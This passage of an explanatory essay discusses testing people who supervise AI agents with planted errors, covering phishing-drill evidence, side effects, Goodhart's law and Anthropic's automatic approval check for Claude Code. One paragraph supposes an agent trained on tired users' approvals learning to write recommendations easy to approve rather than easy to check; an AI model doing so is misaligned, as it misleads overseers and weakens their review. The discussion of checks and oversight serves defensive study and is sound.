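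In the same paper's other experiment, 192 people each discussed four difficult questions with an older AI model that was right 75% of the time. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every answer the model gave. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This group did better on the questions that the model got wrong, though its overall accuracy was not clearly higher (73% against 69%). The finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs replicating. Still, a refund screen could easily show the best reason to refuse beside the agent's reason to pay.

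It may also help to have people decide before they see the advice. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a researcher reports that people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. But in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, participants who judged first did worse once the advice became completely wrong. An employer should therefore test this order on its own staff before requiring it.

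### Side effects

A rising catch rate can hide several kinds of damage, so the tester should decide what else to measure before the programme starts.

| Side effect | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| **More false rejections** | The catch rate and the false rejection rate rise together |
| **Slower work** | Clerks take longer over sound refunds, and the queue grows |
| **Resentment** | Clerks report fewer of their own mistakes, and more of them ask to leave the team |
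| **Checking only for familiar flaws** | Clerks catch the flaws from earlier rounds but not new kinds |
| **Managers improving the score instead of the review** | Test scores rise, but rechecks of real refunds find as many errors as before |

Suppose a course raises the clerks' catch rate from 60% to 75% and their false rejection rate from 5% to 12%. Their d′ falls slightly, from 1.90 to 1.85, so they have become more suspicious but no better at telling good refunds from bad ones.

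False alarms are less of a problem if someone can sort them with little effort. Employees in the study by Lain and colleagues sent in 7,191 reports of emails that were not part of the exercise, and about half of those emails were harmless. Software handled most of the reports, leaving about 1.5 a day for people to decide. A shop that wants clerks to escalate doubtful refunds would need a similar way to sort them, or the manager will end up with a backlog.

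Planted errors can also disrupt the work of people who aren't being tested. The company in that study had prepared a fake email that appeared to be from a senior executive asking for money, but cancelled it after it caused confusion. An agent's fake recommendation could cause similar confusion if a clerk phones the warehouse about a coat that doesn't exist.

The evidence on whether employees resent being tested is mixed. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees spoke well of phishing exercises, but also studies that found stress and fatigue. People who volunteer for an interview may mind the exercises least. San Diego assured its staff that the results would not affect their employment. In American Banker, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends sharing the results anonymously with the whole team, which lets everyone learn from a miss.

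Managers can improve a test score without improving supervision. Failure rates on San Diego's hardest and easiest emails differed by 29 percentage points, about 17 times the average effect of the training. A manager whose bonus depended on the failure rate could lower it far more by choosing easier emails than by training staff. Mitchell and colleagues warn about this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure tends to become unreliable once people are rewarded for improving it. They also warn that monitoring meant to support reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may later use the data to judge performance. Having an outside tester choose the items removes the temptation to pick easy ones, but keeping employers from using the data to judge performance requires limiting who sees individual results.

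### When scores stay low

Some teams will still score badly after the organisation has fixed the screen, taught the rules and reduced the workload. Hunter and colleagues propose continuing the drills as a standard part of risk management. People who keep failing after a warning would take a course on techniques such as checklists and guided reflection. If many people fail, the organisation would add fail-safes or change how it makes the decisions.

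The best argument for drills is that they show the employer where supervision is poor before a real error does harm, which is useful even if they never make anyone more careful. Hunter and colleagues add that insurers might charge less to companies that run drills. The warnings and courses are the weak part, since similar measures showed little benefit in the phishing trials. The case for drills would be much stronger if a randomised trial found that people who had been through them caught more of an agent's real mistakes several months later, without rejecting more of its sound recommendations.

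Mitchell and colleagues think the main responsibility lies with the companies that build and deploy agents. They argue that supervising a capable agent weakens the attention and skill that supervision requires, so a low score is a predictable result of the job. Developers should design approval screens that support people's judgement, and employers should provide enough time, unaided practice and scheduled breaks, which help even people who are too tired to notice their own tiredness.

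The paper also describes a possible feedback loop, though it reports no measurements of it. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to write recommendations that are easy to approve instead of easy to check.

Mitchell and colleagues' proposals draw on a large body of research, but nobody has tested them together on people who supervise agents. Support that looks sensible can fail, as the research questions did in *Confirmation Bias*. Some of the measures are also expensive, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. The best evidence for their approach would be a seeded test in which the same people caught many more flaws after a change to the screen or the workload, as Team B did.

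Anthropic moved routine approvals in Claude Code to its automatic check, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. The main evidence for moving approvals to the check is the trial in which it stopped far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did.

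Another advantage of software is that a developer can correct it after a failed test and give every user the improvement. In Apollo Research's tests with new attacks, the strengthened check caught about half of those that the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught. No training in the phishing trials had a comparable effect on people.

The approach leaves people with the rare and difficult decisions. They may handle these better because they have fewer of them, or worse because they are out of practice. Anthropic has not published a test of how well people review the high-stakes changes it leaves to them. Good results on such a test would support this division of labour, as would evidence that the check stops most of the agent's real mistakes and few of its sound actions.

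The refund shop could divide the work in a similar way. Software can compare dates more reliably than clerks can, so it could block late returns automatically while the clerks concentrated on whether the customer wanted a refund. If the clerks still missed too many unwanted refunds, the shop would have to limit the damage, for example by capping the refunds the agent can recommend or holding payments for a day. Hunter and colleagues' most extreme option is to stop using the AI system, which they consider appropriate when it regularly makes dangerous mistakes that staff miss.
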